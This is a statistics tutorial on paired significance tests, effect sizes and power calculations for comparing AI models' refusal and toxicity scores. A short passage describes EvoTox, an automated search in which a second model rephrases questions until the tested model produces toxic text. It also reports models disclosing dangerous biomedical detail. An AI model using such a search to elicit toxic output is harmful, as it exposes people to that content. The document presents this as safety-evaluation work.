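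Kimi K2.6 has the opposite mismatch on VLSBench, where the rates imply about 376 additional failures and the counts imply 154. Both the rates and the counts show more failures with tools for every model on every benchmark, so the direction of the effect is consistent. Its size and p-value for a particular model are less certain.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test for toxicity and hate scores

Suppose the developer also uses a classifier to score the toxicity of both models' responses to 12 prompts, from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. Two of the differences (B minus A) are zero. The other ten are +0.02, −0.01, +0.05, +0.08, −0.03, +0.11, +0.04, +0.19, −0.06 and +0.30. B's response was more toxic than A's on seven prompts and less toxic on three.

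The calculation starts by setting the zeros aside and ordering the remaining differences by size, ignoring their signs. The smallest gets rank 1.

| Difference | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 | +0.04 | +0.05 | −0.06 | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.19 | +0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The decreases have ranks 1, 3 and 6, which add up to 10. The increases have the rest, which add up to 45. The total is always m(m + 1)/2 for m non-zero differences, here 55, which gives a quick check on the arithmetic. (The rank-biserial correlation comes from the same two sums.)

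Calculating the p-value again means treating the sign of each rank as a fair coin toss, so ten signs can fall in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. The ranks of the decreases add up to 0 in one way (no decreases) and to 3 in two ways (rank 3 alone, or ranks 1 and 2 together). The totals from 0 to 10 can occur in 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 ways respectively, or 43 ways in all. The probability of a total of 10 or less is therefore 43/1,024 = 0.042. Doubling it to include equally extreme results in the other direction gives an exact two-sided p-value of 0.084.

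#### What the test assumes

Tossing a coin for each sign is justified if the differences are symmetric about zero under the null hypothesis, so that a rise of any given size is as likely as a fall of the same size. This is true if the change had no effect at all on the model's scores, because the labels A and B are then interchangeable. The scores do not need to follow a normal distribution.

A significant result is evidence against that symmetry, but it does not by itself establish that the mean or median difference is non-zero. If the differences are symmetric about some center, that center is both the mean and the median, so the test concerns both. If the differences are skewed, the test can disagree with the mean, because it is sensitive to how often the averages of pairs of differences are positive. The ten non-zero differences give 55 such averages, counting each difference paired with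 itself, and 45 are positive, which equals the rank sum of the increases. Most of these averages can be positive even when the mean difference is not.

Toxicity differences can easily be lopsided, since most responses score near zero and a few score very high. In another set of 12 prompts, toxicity might fall by 0.01 on one prompt, 0.02 on the next and so on up to 0.11, then rise by 0.90 on the last. Average toxicity would rise by 0.02, because the one large increase outweighs the eleven small decreases. But the decreases have a rank sum of 66 and the increase has 12, so the Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.034, and a developer might report a significant improvement.

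The Wilcoxon test also assumes that the sizes of differences are comparable, which is doubtful for an ordinal scale such as *CARE*'s. It would give every one-point change the same rank, wherever on the scale the change occurred.

### Other tests for graded scores

Three other tests suit the same kind of data. The sign test uses only the direction of each difference, and is calculated the same way as the exact McNemar test, with increases and decreases in place of gained and lost refusals. The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error and compares the result with a distribution that is correct when the differences are normal. The sign-flip permutation test keeps the sizes of the differences, reverses their signs in every possible combination, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

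Applied to the 12 toxicity prompts, whose average difference is +0.0575, they give these results:

| Test | Information used | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Direction | 0.344 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Direction and rank | 0.084 |
| Paired t-test | Actual differences | 0.076 |
| Sign-flip permutation test of the average | Actual differences | 0.068 |

The sign test has the highest p-value because it ignores the size of the differences, and the four largest are all increases. On an ordinal scale, though, it may be the only one of the four tests whose assumptions hold, since it requires only a judgment of which of two responses is worse.

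The t-test has a different weakness, which is its sensitivity to extreme values. The University of Minnesota course notes *General Instructions* describe t procedures as highly non-robust because they use the actual numbers. If the largest toxicity increase were +0.90 instead of +0.30, model B would look worse, but the t-test's p-value would rise from 0.076 to 0.18 because the extreme value inflates the standard error more than it raises the average. The other three p-values would stay the same.

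#### Permuting scenarios instead of prompts

A sign-flip test is also convenient when prompts come in groups, because the evaluator can flip the signs of all the differences in a group together. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) tested whether five AI systems would reveal dangerous biomedical information. Their 480 prompts came from 24 scenarios, each written in 20 ways. For each system and scenario, they calculated the share of the 20 responses that disclosed detailed technical information. An evaluator could then compare two systems using the 24 differences in this share, one per scenario.

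If two systems were equally prone to disclosure, each scenario's difference would be as likely to favor one as the other. The signs of the 24 differences have about 16.8 million possible combinations, so Zhu and colleagues planned to go through all of them where feasible and otherwise use a large random sample. Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed details in 36.7% of responses and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 49.2%. The p-value for this 12.5-point gap was 0.056 after correction for ten comparisons. A simple comparison of the two percentages that treated all 480 prompts as independent would have given a p-value below 0.001.

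The 95% confidence interval for the same gap ran from −24.0 to −0.4 points, which excludes zero even though the p-value was above 0.05. The interval came from a different procedure, which repeatedly drew 24 scenarios at random from the original 24, with repeats allowed. Two reasonable methods can disagree about significance when the evidence is this close to the threshold. The correction for multiple comparisons cannot explain the disagreement, because the method used leaves the largest of the ten p-values unchanged, and this was the largest.

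Sign-flipping assumes the same symmetry under the null hypothesis as the Wilcoxon test, which is in effect a sign-flip test on ranks. Neither test can correct for groups that are related to one another.

#### Questions about average toxicity

An evaluator should use a test of means, such as the paired t-test or the sign-flip test of the average, when a decision depends on the average score. For example, a company that expects model B to write millions of responses may want to know whether total toxicity will rise, in which case a few very toxic responses should count for more than many tiny improvements. The Wilcoxon test is a better fit when the question is whether scores tend to shift in one direction across prompts.

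A test of means cannot make up for a lack of data, and the main remedy is to use more prompts. In the set with eleven small decreases and one increase of 0.90, the paired t-test gives p = 0.81. A single response determines the sign of the average, and we can learn almost nothing from 12 prompts about how often such responses occur. The sign-flip test also has trouble with lopsided data, since a real distribution can have an average of zero without being symmetric.

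Averages also treat a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 as equal to a rise from 0.8 to 0.9, which is hard to justify for a score that does not measure severity. If the main concern is seriously toxic output, the evaluator can set a threshold in advance, label each response as above or below it, and use McNemar's test. This discards information about smaller changes, but the result is easier to interpret.

### Zeros and ties

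Frank Wilcoxon, who introduced the signed-rank test in 1945, later recommended discarding differences of zero, as in the calculation above. In 1959, the statistician John Pratt showed that this can have absurd consequences. One of Pratt's examples has 13 differences:

0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17, −18

Without the zero, the one-sided p-value for an increase is 0.017. Subtracting 0.5 from every difference should weaken the evidence for an increase, but the p-value falls to 0.013. This happens because the former zero becomes a small decrease with rank 1, which raises the ranks of all the increases.

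Pratt's alternative includes the zeros when assigning ranks but leaves their ranks out of the sums. In the toxicity example, the two zeros take up ranks 1 and 2, and the ten other differences get ranks 3 to 12. The decreases now have ranks 3, 5 and 8, which add up to 16, and the ranks of the increases add up to 59. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of signs, 51 give the decreases a total of 16 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 102/1,024, or just under 0.100.

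The gap between the two methods can widen as the number of zeros grows. Suppose the same ten differences came from 120 prompts, with 110 zeros. Discarding the zeros still gives p = 0.084, while Pratt's method gives 0.131. Pratt's method now assigns the ten differences ranks 111 to 120, which are proportionally so close that the size of a difference hardly matters, and the test behaves more like a sign test.

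The Minnesota notes favor ranking the zeros because zero is smaller than any other difference. GraphPad, which makes the statistics program Prism, also finds Pratt's method more intuitive because it does not ignore data. But Conover's *On methods of handling ties in the wilcoxon signed-rank test* (1973) found that each method is more efficient than the other for some distributions, and the evaluator does not know which distribution the data come from. Either method is reasonable if the evaluator chooses it in advance and reports the number of zeros.

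If the evaluator doesn't choose how to handle zero differences, the software's default applies. SciPy, a widely used Python library, discards zeros by default but also offers Pratt's method. JMP, a commercial statistics program, uses Pratt's method, and Prism lets the user choose. Two analysts with the same 12 toxicity scores could therefore report different p-values without either making a mistake.

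Ties are differences of equal size, such as +0.04 and −0.04. They share the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy, so two differences tied for ranks 4 and 5 both get 4.5. A judge that gives whole-number grades will produce many ties. Computer arithmetic can break ties, because a computer may store two differences of 0.05 as slightly different numbers. SciPy's documentation gives an example with four pairs in which this error changes the p-value from 0.5 to 0.5625. It advises calculating and rounding the differences before running the test.

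Zeros and ties also affect how SciPy calculates the p-value. By default, it calculates an exact p-value for up to 50 differences if there are no zeros or ties. If there are any, it tries every combination of signs for 13 or fewer differences and uses a normal approximation for larger sets. According to the documentation, this approximation may not be very accurate for sets just above the limit. For the toxicity data, it would give a p-value of 0.074 instead of 0.084. An evaluator can avoid the approximation by requesting a permutation test.

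### The smallest p-value a sample can give

With m non-zero pairs, no exact two-sided McNemar, sign, Wilcoxon or sign-flip test can give a p-value below 2/2ᵐ. That is the probability of the strongest possible result, in which the differences are all positive or all negative, if each difference is equally likely to have either sign.

| Non-zero pairs | Smallest exact two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
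| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.008 |

With five or fewer non-zero pairs, the test can therefore never reach significance at the 0.05 level, however many prompts the evaluation contains. If two models each refuse at least 118 of 120 prompts, neither can refuse more than two prompts that the other answers. The most lopsided split is then 2 to 0 and the lowest possible p-value is 0.5, so the evaluator could know before running the test that the result will not be significant.

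Some methods give p-values below these limits, which is a reason for caution. The normal approximation to the Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.043 for five untied differences in the same direction. SciPy would use this approximation by default for 120 prompts with 115 zeros, and would report a significant result that the exact calculation rules out. The mid-p version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.031 for a 5 to 0 split. Its false-alarm rate stays below 5% across a range of discordant-pair counts, but with exactly five discordant pairs, a split that extreme occurs 6.25% of the time when both directions are equally likely. The t-test has no such floor because it assumes a particular shape for the distribution.

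*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) gives an example in which significance was impossible. The study examined how language models' medical recommendations respond to patients' preferences. One part tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to take more account of those preferences, using a single cardiology case and 13 versions of the patient's statement. The model rated how aggressive its own recommendation was from 1 to 5, and Basu used Wilcoxon tests to compare each prompting method with the original prompt.

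Each comparison had 13 pairs, but only two or five of them were non-zero:

| Prompting method | Non-zero pairs | p reported | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the advice for opposite values | 2 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| List the patient's values first | 2 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| Add a second model as ethics auditor | 2 | 1.000 | 0.5 |
| Give worked examples | 5 | 0.313 | 0.0625 |
| Score options in a decision matrix | 5 | 0.813 | 0.0625 |
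| Report the model's own default values | 5 | 0.813 | 0.0625 |

In the first two rows, every score that changed moved in the same direction, but the p-value was still 0.5, the lowest possible with two non-zero pairs. With six tests, Basu required a p-value below 0.0083, which would have taken at least eight non-zero pairs, all changing in the same direction.

The ethics auditor's row also provides an unplanned check on noise, because the study recorded the auditor's comments but did not use them to revise the recommendation. The study had therefore run the original prompt twice at a temperature of zero, and two of the 13 scores still changed, one in each direction. Two other methods changed at most two scores each.

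Basu acknowledges the limited power and calls for a larger study. In the discussion, Basu nevertheless takes the nonsignificant gains as a sign that prompting alone is unlikely to solve the problem. These Wilcoxon tests cannot support that conclusion, because they would have been nonsignificant even if every non-zero difference had been in the same direction.

The same limit can apply to yes-or-no scores. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) compares how often models reject flawed cases under different prompts. With one change of prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 went from rejecting 15 of 20 cases to rejecting 18, a rise of 15 percentage points. It rejected four cases it had previously accepted and accepted one it had previously rejected, so McNemar's test gives p = 0.38. If all five changes had been new rejections, the model would have rejected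 all 20 cases, but the p-value would still have been 0.0625.

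## Computing and reading the rank-biserial correlation

The Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.084 for the 12 toxicity prompts. The rank-biserial correlation, r, uses the same two rank sums to measure how consistently the scores rose:

r = (W+ − W−) / (W+ + W−)

W+ is the rank sum of the increases and W− is the rank sum of the decreases. For the toxicity prompts these are 45 and 10, so r = (45 − 10)/(45 + 10) = 0.64. The correlation is 1 if every non-zero difference is an increase, −1 if every one is a decrease, and 0 if the two rank sums are equal.

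Kerby's *The Simple Difference Formula* (2014) explains r as the share of the evidence that favors a hypothesis minus the share that goes against it. Here the hypothesis is that B is more toxic than A. Increases account for 82% of the rank sum and decreases for 18%, so r is 0.64. Counting prompts instead of ranks gives 0.40, since seven of the ten changes were increases and three were decreases. The rank-biserial value is higher because the four largest changes were all increases.

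r is also the share of the Wilcoxon test's pairwise averages that are positive (45 of 55) minus the share that are negative (10 of 55). For a larger population of prompts, it estimates how much more often the average of two randomly chosen changes would be a rise than a fall.

### Two statistics with one name

The name "rank-biserial correlation" predates the version for pairs. *Rank-Biserial Correlation* (Cureton, 1956) correlates a ranking with a division into two groups, such as men and women. Existing rank correlations could not reach 1 in this case, because a two-way division has far fewer levels than a ranking. Cureton therefore compared every member of one group with every member of the other. In the paper's example, groups of six and four give 24 comparisons, of which 21 go in the expected direction and 2 go the other way. Because of ties, at most 23 could have gone in the expected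 direction, so the coefficient is (21 − 2)/23 = 0.83.

The two-group version of the rank-biserial correlation is used with the Mann–Whitney test, which compares separate groups. The matched-pairs version is used with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and uses only the difference within each pair. *rank_biserial*, the manual page for a function in the R package effectsize, covers both under one name and notes that the two-group version is also called Cliff's delta.

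The two versions can give very different results for the same data. In the refusal example, the 20 discordant pairs all have differences of the same size, so they share the average rank of 10.5. The matched-pairs value is therefore (6 − 14)/20 = −0.40. The two-group version compares each of B's 120 scores with each of A's 120 scores, including scores from different prompts. B refuses and A complies in 11.75% of these comparisons, and the reverse happens in 18.42%, so the result is −0.067. For yes-or-no scores, this equals B's refusal rate minus A's.

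The effectsize function treats the data as two separate groups unless the analyst specifies that they are paired, so it's possible to compute the wrong version by accident. The sign can also be wrong. The function subtracts the second set of scores from the first, so entering A and then B gives −0.64 for the toxicity data, which looks like an improvement. Mangiafico's *Matched-pairs rank biserial correlation coefficient* describes another R function that uses the same convention and may also put the groups in alphabetical order. It's safest to check the sign against a few individual prompts.

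### Why evaluators use it

The correlation r is useful mainly because it is computed from the same ranks as the Wilcoxon test, so both always show the same direction of change, whereas the average change can have the opposite sign. Because r ranges from −1 to 1, it also allows comparison between a classifier's scores from 0 to 1 and a judge's grades from 0 to 9, although equal values of r need not mean equally serious changes.

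Extreme values have little influence on r. If the largest toxicity increase were +0.90 instead of +0.30, the average difference would nearly double, from 0.058 to 0.108, but r would still be 0.64.

### How large r can be by chance

On many published scales, 0.64 is a large effect, yet the test result was not significant. These two facts are compatible because r varies a great deal when few pairs have changed. If the change to the model had no effect and there are no ties, the standard deviation of r is:

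SD = √[ 2(2m + 1) / (3m(m + 1)) ]

Here m is the number of pairs with a non-zero difference. When m = 10, the standard deviation is 0.36, so a correlation of 0.64 is only about 1.8 standard deviations from zero. The standard deviation falls to 0.26 when m = 20 and 0.16 when m = 50.

The exact probabilities for ten pairs come from the same 1,024 combinations of signs as the p-value. Even if neither direction is more likely, the absolute value of r is at least 0.5 in 16% of samples and at least 0.3 in 43%. A medium or large r from ten changed prompts is therefore weak evidence of a real change. It is equally weak evidence that the change is small, since a strong real effect would also often produce a value like 0.64.

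### Unchanged prompts

The usual version of r leaves out every pair with a difference of zero. This is why it is −0.40 for refusals even though the refusal rate fell by only 6.7 points. If the developer had tested 1,200 prompts and found the same 14 losses and 6 gains, the rate would have fallen by less than a point and r would still be −0.40. For yes-or-no scores, the link between the two measures is exact:

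change in rate = r × share of prompts that changed

In the example, this is −0.40 × 20/120 = −0.067. The r value shows how one-sided the changes were, and the share of changed prompts shows how common they were, so the result is incomplete without both.

Dickey, Kuperus and colleagues (2025) explain this well in *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS*, which reports surveys of students before and after a class on using generative AI. They note that r describes the change only "among respondents who shifted their rating" and publish the full distribution of answers beside r.

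#### A study of harm in prompts and responses

Unchanged pairs were common in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), a study of how models respond to harmful text. The study paired each of 1,250 prompts with its response, rather than pairing two models' responses. GPT-4 answered 289 of the prompts and GPT-5.1 answered the other 961. Human annotators rated every prompt and response from 0 (safe) to 3 (high severity) for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, and the analysis used the highest of the four ratings.

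| Response compared with prompt | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Less severe | 763 | 61.0% |
| Equally severe | 447 | 35.8% |
| More severe | 40 | 3.2% |

Hu and colleagues report a Wilcoxon p-value below 0.001 and these percentages, but no rank-biserial correlation. Their counts imply it would be between −0.94 and −0.98. A reader who saw only that number might think nearly every response was milder than its prompt, even though more than a third were equally severe.

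The 447 unchanged pairs also include two very different outcomes. In 364 of them, both the prompt and the response were safe, so there was no harm to reduce. In the other 83, a harmful prompt received an equally harmful response. Those 83 are almost 10% of all the harmful prompts, but r excludes them along with the safe pairs. The refusal example has the same problem, because both models refused 88 of its 100 unchanged prompts and complied with the other 12. An evaluator should report the counts for the two outcomes separately.

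A value close to −1 also makes it easy to overlook the 40 responses that were more severe than their prompts. Of these, 32 came from prompts with no harmful content. One prompt described the thumbscrew as an early modern torture instrument, and the model added details of how the device crushed fingers and broke bones.

In a second test by Hu and colleagues, six models answered the same 600 public prompts. Overall, severity did not change in 52.9% of the pairs, fell in 41.1% and rose in 5.9%. These figures are less reliable because a judge model supplied the ratings. On the first set of responses, only 23% of the judge's harmful labels matched those of the human annotators.

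#### Different treatments of zeros

Pratt's method, which includes zeros in the ranking, does not solve the problem, because software also differs in whether the zeros' ranks count towards the denominator of r. The online guide *Non Parametric Effect Sizes* gives an example in which ten people tried two sleep drugs. It reports an r of 0.982 and wrongly states that one person showed a decline. Nine people slept longer with the second drug and one had no change, and the guide's test output shows a rank sum of zero for declines. The value of 0.982 is 54/55, so the zero received rank 1 and stayed in the denominator. The effectsize function would discard the zero and return 1.

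The choice hardly matters with one zero in ten pairs, but it can matter enormously in a safety evaluation. The following table applies three treatments to the ten toxicity differences, first with the original 2 zeros and then with 110:

| Treatment of zeros | r with 12 prompts | r with 120 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Discard before ranking | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Rank, then leave out of both rank sums | 0.57 | 0.41 |
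| Rank, and keep in the denominator | 0.55 | 0.07 |

With many zeros, the second treatment, Pratt's, approaches 0.40, the value from counting increases and decreases, so it still doesn't reflect how rare changes were. The third shrinks as zeros accumulate, but a value of 0.07 could mean either a few one-sided changes or many nearly balanced ones. Discarding zeros and reporting their number beside r is easier to interpret.

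### The size of the changes

Ranks also discard the distance between scores. Suppose model A has a toxicity score of 0.001 on each of 100 prompts and model B has a score of 0.002. Model B scores higher on every prompt, so r = 1 and the p-value is practically zero, but no reader would notice the difference in toxicity. If the scores were 0.1 and 0.9, r would also be 1.

The rank-biserial correlation can suggest an improvement when average toxicity has risen. In the earlier set of eleven small decreases and one increase of 0.90, r is (12 − 66)/78 = −0.69. Resistance to outliers is an advantage if the extreme score is a scorer's mistake, but if the score is accurate, it may be the most important finding in the evaluation.

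### The other r: Z divided by √N

Many papers report a different effect size for the Wilcoxon test and also call it r. They take the test's Z value, which is the number of standard deviations between the observed rank sum and the value expected under the null hypothesis, and divide it by the square root of the sample size. When there are no ties, Z equals the rank-biserial correlation divided by its standard deviation under the null hypothesis. Dividing again by √m gives:

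Z/√m = rank-biserial r × √[ 3(m + 1) / (2(2m + 1)) ]

Without ties, the last factor is 0.89 for ten non-zero pairs and approaches 0.87 as the number of pairs grows. With more than one pair, this version then cannot reach 1 even if every score moves in the same direction. With many ties the factor is closer to 1, and for yes-or-no scores it is exactly 1 if the calculation of Z allows for ties.

The choice of N causes more confusion. For the toxicity data, Z is 1.78, and dividing it by √N gives 0.56 with the 10 non-zero pairs, 0.51 with all 12 pairs, and 0.36 with all 24 scores. In the refusal example, the result is −0.40 with the 20 discordant pairs and −0.16 with all 120.

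Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, show how much this can affect a published table. They asked 14 physicians to rate two ways of questioning a database of patient records. One answered each question immediately, and the other could ask for clarification. The table gives both Z and r, so a reader can work out which N they used:

| Measure | Z | r reported | N implied | r with N = 14 |
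|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall usability | −3.30 | −0.88 | 14 | −0.88 |
| Intention to use it | −3.06 | −0.88 | 12 | −0.82 |
| Ease of use | −2.55 | −0.85 | 9 | −0.68 |
| Confidence in using it | −2.37 | −0.89 | 7 | −0.63 |

The N in each row appears to be the number of physicians whose ratings differed. Confidence has the largest reported effect, even though half of the physicians gave both systems the same score, and the highest p-value of the four (0.018). The Z values for usability, intention and confidence are the most extreme possible for 14, 12 and 7 untied pairs, so the rank-biserial correlation would be −1 for all three. Lee and colleagues report −0.88 and −0.89 because their effect size measure can't get any closer to −1 with samples of those sizes.

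A paper should therefore state the formula and N it used. If it reports Z and the number of non-zero pairs, m, and there are few ties, a reader can recover the rank-biserial correlation by dividing Z/√m by the factor above.

### Small, medium and large

Researchers often label values of r by size. In *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results*, a study of bug-locating software, Asad, Yasir and colleagues (2026) use the rank-biserial formula and call values below 0.1 trivial, 0.1 to 0.3 small, 0.3 to 0.5 medium, and 0.5 or more large. Dickey and colleagues use almost the same bands, but warn that the labels are sensitive to context and sample size and do not measure educational importance.

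The effectsize manual shows how to apply a scale with lower thresholds, by the psychologists Funder and Ozer (2019), in which a correlation of 0.3 is large and 0.4 is very large. The refusal result of −0.40 is therefore very large on this scale but medium on the earlier one. Lee and colleagues also call values above 0.5 large, but they apply that threshold to Z/√N. In large samples without ties, a Z/√N of 0.5 corresponds to a rank-biserial correlation of about 0.58, so the same result can be large in one paper and medium in another.

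None of these scales accounts for harm. A "small" effect could include a model starting to answer several requests for weapons instructions, while a "large" one could consist of toxicity changes in the third decimal place. The evaluator can omit the labels and report the value, along with how the responses to the prompts changed.

### Intervals for r

A confidence interval shows how little ten changed prompts can establish about r, but the common methods have problems in samples this small. The effectsize package uses Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that an interval cannot go beyond them:

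z = ½ ln[ (1 + r) / (1 − r) ]

The software adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors on this scale and converts both ends back to r. For the toxicity data, z is 0.75 and the standard error is 0.36, so the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.90. It excludes zero, which conflicts with the test's p-value of 0.084.

The conflict between the interval and the test comes from the choice of standard error. *rank diff*, the package's source code, applies the standard error of r to the transformed value, z. According to a comment in the code, the mathematically expected standard error was too large in simulations. But z is always further from zero than r, so the interval can exclude zero when the test is not significant. An evaluator should not use such an interval to claim significance.

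Another method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the observed pairs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates r each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Mangiafico's function draws 1,000 samples by default. According to its manual, the interval may be unreliable, or the procedure may fail, when r is extreme or some counts are small.

In the toxicity data, only 3 of the 12 prompts had decreases, so a new sample of 12 has a 0.75¹² = 3.2% chance of including none of them, in which case r is 1. Because this happens more than 2.5% of the time, the upper end of the interval should be exactly 1, even though the three observed decreases rule out a population in which every change is an increase. The failure is worse if all the observed changes are increases. With five increases and no decreases, r is 1 in every new sample that contains a change, so the interval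 runs from 1 to 1, although the exact p-value for the same data is 0.0625.

Yes-or-no scores allow an exact interval instead. In the refusal example, 14 of 20 changes were losses, and the standard exact interval for that proportion runs from 45.7% to 88.1%. Since r is the share of gains minus the share of losses, this gives an interval for r from −0.76 to 0.09. The interval includes zero, which agrees with the exact McNemar test, but it also includes values at which losses are more than seven times as common as gains. It applies only to prompts on which the two models differ, so readers still need the number of unchanged prompts.

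### Probability of superiority

Some readers find a probability easier to understand than a correlation. The probability of superiority for pairs is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt has a positive difference, plus half the chance that its difference is zero. A value of 0.5 means increases and decreases are equally common. The estimate is (7 + 1)/12 = 0.67 for toxicity and (6 + 50)/120 = 0.47 for refusals.

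*Non Parametric Effect Sizes* gives this definition but then calculates the probability as (r + 1)/2, which is correct for two separate groups but not for pairs. Here the formula gives 0.82 for toxicity and 0.30 for refusals, neither of which matches the definition. The 0.82 is the share of the rank sum that comes from increases, whereas the definition counts every prompt equally and includes those that did not change. The discrepancy is greatest when most prompts are unchanged. For refusals, a reader could take 0.30 as evidence of a drastic shift, when most prompts gave the same result and the correct value is 0.47.

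The two scales are also easy to confuse. A probability of superiority of 0.5 means no tendency in either direction, but many researchers would call a rank-biserial correlation of 0.5 large. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) provides an example from toxicity testing. Its tool, EvoTox, searches for ordinary-sounding prompts that lead a model to produce toxic text. It starts with a question that might provoke a harmful answer and asks a second language model to rephrase it in several ways. Perspective API scores the tested model's responses for toxicity, and the rephrasing that drew the most toxic response starts the next round.

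In their abstract, Corbo and colleagues report effect sizes for EvoTox of up to 1.0 against random search and up to 0.99 against adversarial attacks, but they don't name the measure. This matters little for the 1.0, which on either scale would mean that EvoTox's responses always scored higher than those from random search. A value of 0.6 would be impossible to judge without knowing the scale.

Even a rank-biserial correlation of 1.0 does not measure how toxic the responses were. A search that raised every score from 0.10 to 0.11 would produce the same value. Corbo and colleagues also asked psychologists and psychotherapists to rate the responses, and these raters perceived the ones found by EvoTox as significantly more toxic than those from the other methods. Their ratings are better evidence that the increase was noticeable than any effect size based on the order of the scores.

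### Changes on the original scale

An evaluator can avoid most of these misunderstandings by also reporting the change in the scorer's own units. The average difference is the obvious choice, but with 12 prompts it can depend heavily on one response. The median difference is more stable but ignores most of the information about the size of the individual differences.

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is a compromise that suits the Wilcoxon test. It is the median of all pairwise averages of the differences, including each difference averaged with itself. The 12 toxicity differences have 78 of these averages, and their median is +0.04. The estimate is closely related to r, because subtracting it from every difference would leave about as many positive averages as negative ones and bring r close to zero.

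The same 78 averages provide a confidence interval. For 12 pairs, the Wilcoxon test's critical value at the 0.05 level is 13, so the interval runs from the 14th smallest average to the 14th largest. Here that is about −0.005 to 0.135. Unlike the effectsize interval for r, it includes zero and so agrees with the test. It also shows that the data are compatible with a typical increase of more than 0.1, which a developer might consider serious. (Some software discards zeros before calculating the estimate, which would raise it from 0.04 to 0.05.)

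| | Refusal, 120 prompts | Toxicity, 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Increases, decreases, zeros | 6, 14, 100 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | −0.40 | 0.64 |
| Average difference | −6.7 percentage points | +0.058 |
| Median difference | 0 | +0.03 |
| Hodges–Lehmann estimate | 0 | +0.04 |

For yes-or-no scores such as refusals, the natural measure is the change in rate. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is not useful for these scores when more than about 71% of the differences are zero, because over half of the pairwise averages are then zero and so is the estimate, which is their median. Like r, the estimate is also resistant to extreme values. For the set with eleven small decreases and one increase of 0.90, it is −0.055, which does not reflect the large increase, the most important response in the set.

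Such responses show up in the results only if the evaluator also counts how many scores cross a harm threshold in each direction, because the differences alone don't contain this information. The toxicity increase of 0.30 could be a change from 0.05 to 0.35, which might still be acceptable, or from 0.60 to 0.90. In Hu and colleagues' ratings, 27.5% of the prompts and 0.6% of the responses were at the highest severity, a far more concrete result than an r near −1. When the threshold is set at any harm, 745 harmful prompts received safe responses, 109 received harmful ones, and 32 safe prompts received harmful ones.

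## Working out what the sample could detect

The exact tests gave p-values of 0.115 for the refusal example and 0.084 for the toxicity example. How much the developer can conclude from these non-significant results depends on how large a change the samples could have revealed. A power calculation links four quantities: the number of prompts, the noise in the differences, the size of the true change and the probability of a significant result, called the power. Any three of them determine the fourth. Before a study, developers usually solve for the number of prompts. If the benchmark has a fixed size, they solve for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true change that the design would detect with a stated power.

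The evaluator has to decide what size of change matters. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises using the smallest change that would alter a decision rather than the change the evaluator hopes to find. Suppose the developer would hold back model B if its refusal rate on harmful requests were 5 percentage points lower than model A's, or one fewer refusal per 20 requests. The calculations below use a two-sided test at the 0.05 level and 80% power unless otherwise noted.

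### Refusal scores

For yes-or-no scores, the number of prompts needed is approximately:

n = [1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

Here δ (delta) is the change in refusal rate that the evaluator wants to detect, and ψ (psi) is the share of prompts that produce discordant pairs. Each prompt's difference is −1, 0 or 1. If the true average change is zero, the differences have a variance of ψ, and a result is significant when the observed average is more than 1.96 × √(ψ/n) from zero. If the true change is δ, the variance is ψ − δ², and about 80% of observed averages pass the cut-off when δ is 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting δ equal to the sum of these two distances and solving for n gives the formula.

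In the refusal example, 20 of 120 pairs are discordant, so ψ is 1/6. Detecting a 5-point change would take about 521 prompts, more than four times as many as the developer used. With 120 prompts, the test can detect a change of about 10 points, such as 16 lost refusals and 4 gained.

The exact test roughly confirms this. With 20 discordant pairs, the result is significant only if they split at least 15 to 5. If the true loss is 10 points, 80% of discordant prompts are losses on average, and the probability of a split at least that uneven is 0.804. If the true loss is 5 points, which is the loss that matters, the probability is only 0.25, so the developer's test would miss it about three times in four.

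The minimum detectable effect is approximately 2.8 times the standard error of the average difference, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The standard error in the example is 3.7 points, which again gives about 10 points. If the prompts were related and had an effective sample size of only 55, the minimum detectable effect would be about 15 points.

The result depends heavily on ψ:

| Discordant pairs | Prompts to detect 5 points | Prompts to detect 10 points | Change that 120 prompts can detect |
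|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 312 | 77 | 8.0 points |
| 16.7% | 521 | 129 | 10.3 points |
| 30% | 939 | 233 | 13.9 points |

Discordant pairs that cancel each other out add noise without adding to the net change, so a higher ψ makes the same change harder to detect. The evaluator has to estimate ψ before the study, from a pilot or an earlier comparison of similar models. Comparing a model with itself shows how many discordant pairs noise alone produces.

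A small pilot leaves ψ uncertain. If the 120 prompts were a pilot for a larger study, the 95% interval for ψ would be about 11% to 24%, and the number of prompts needed to detect a 5-point difference could be from about 340 to 750. Jarmak recommends adding a margin to the sample size for this reason.

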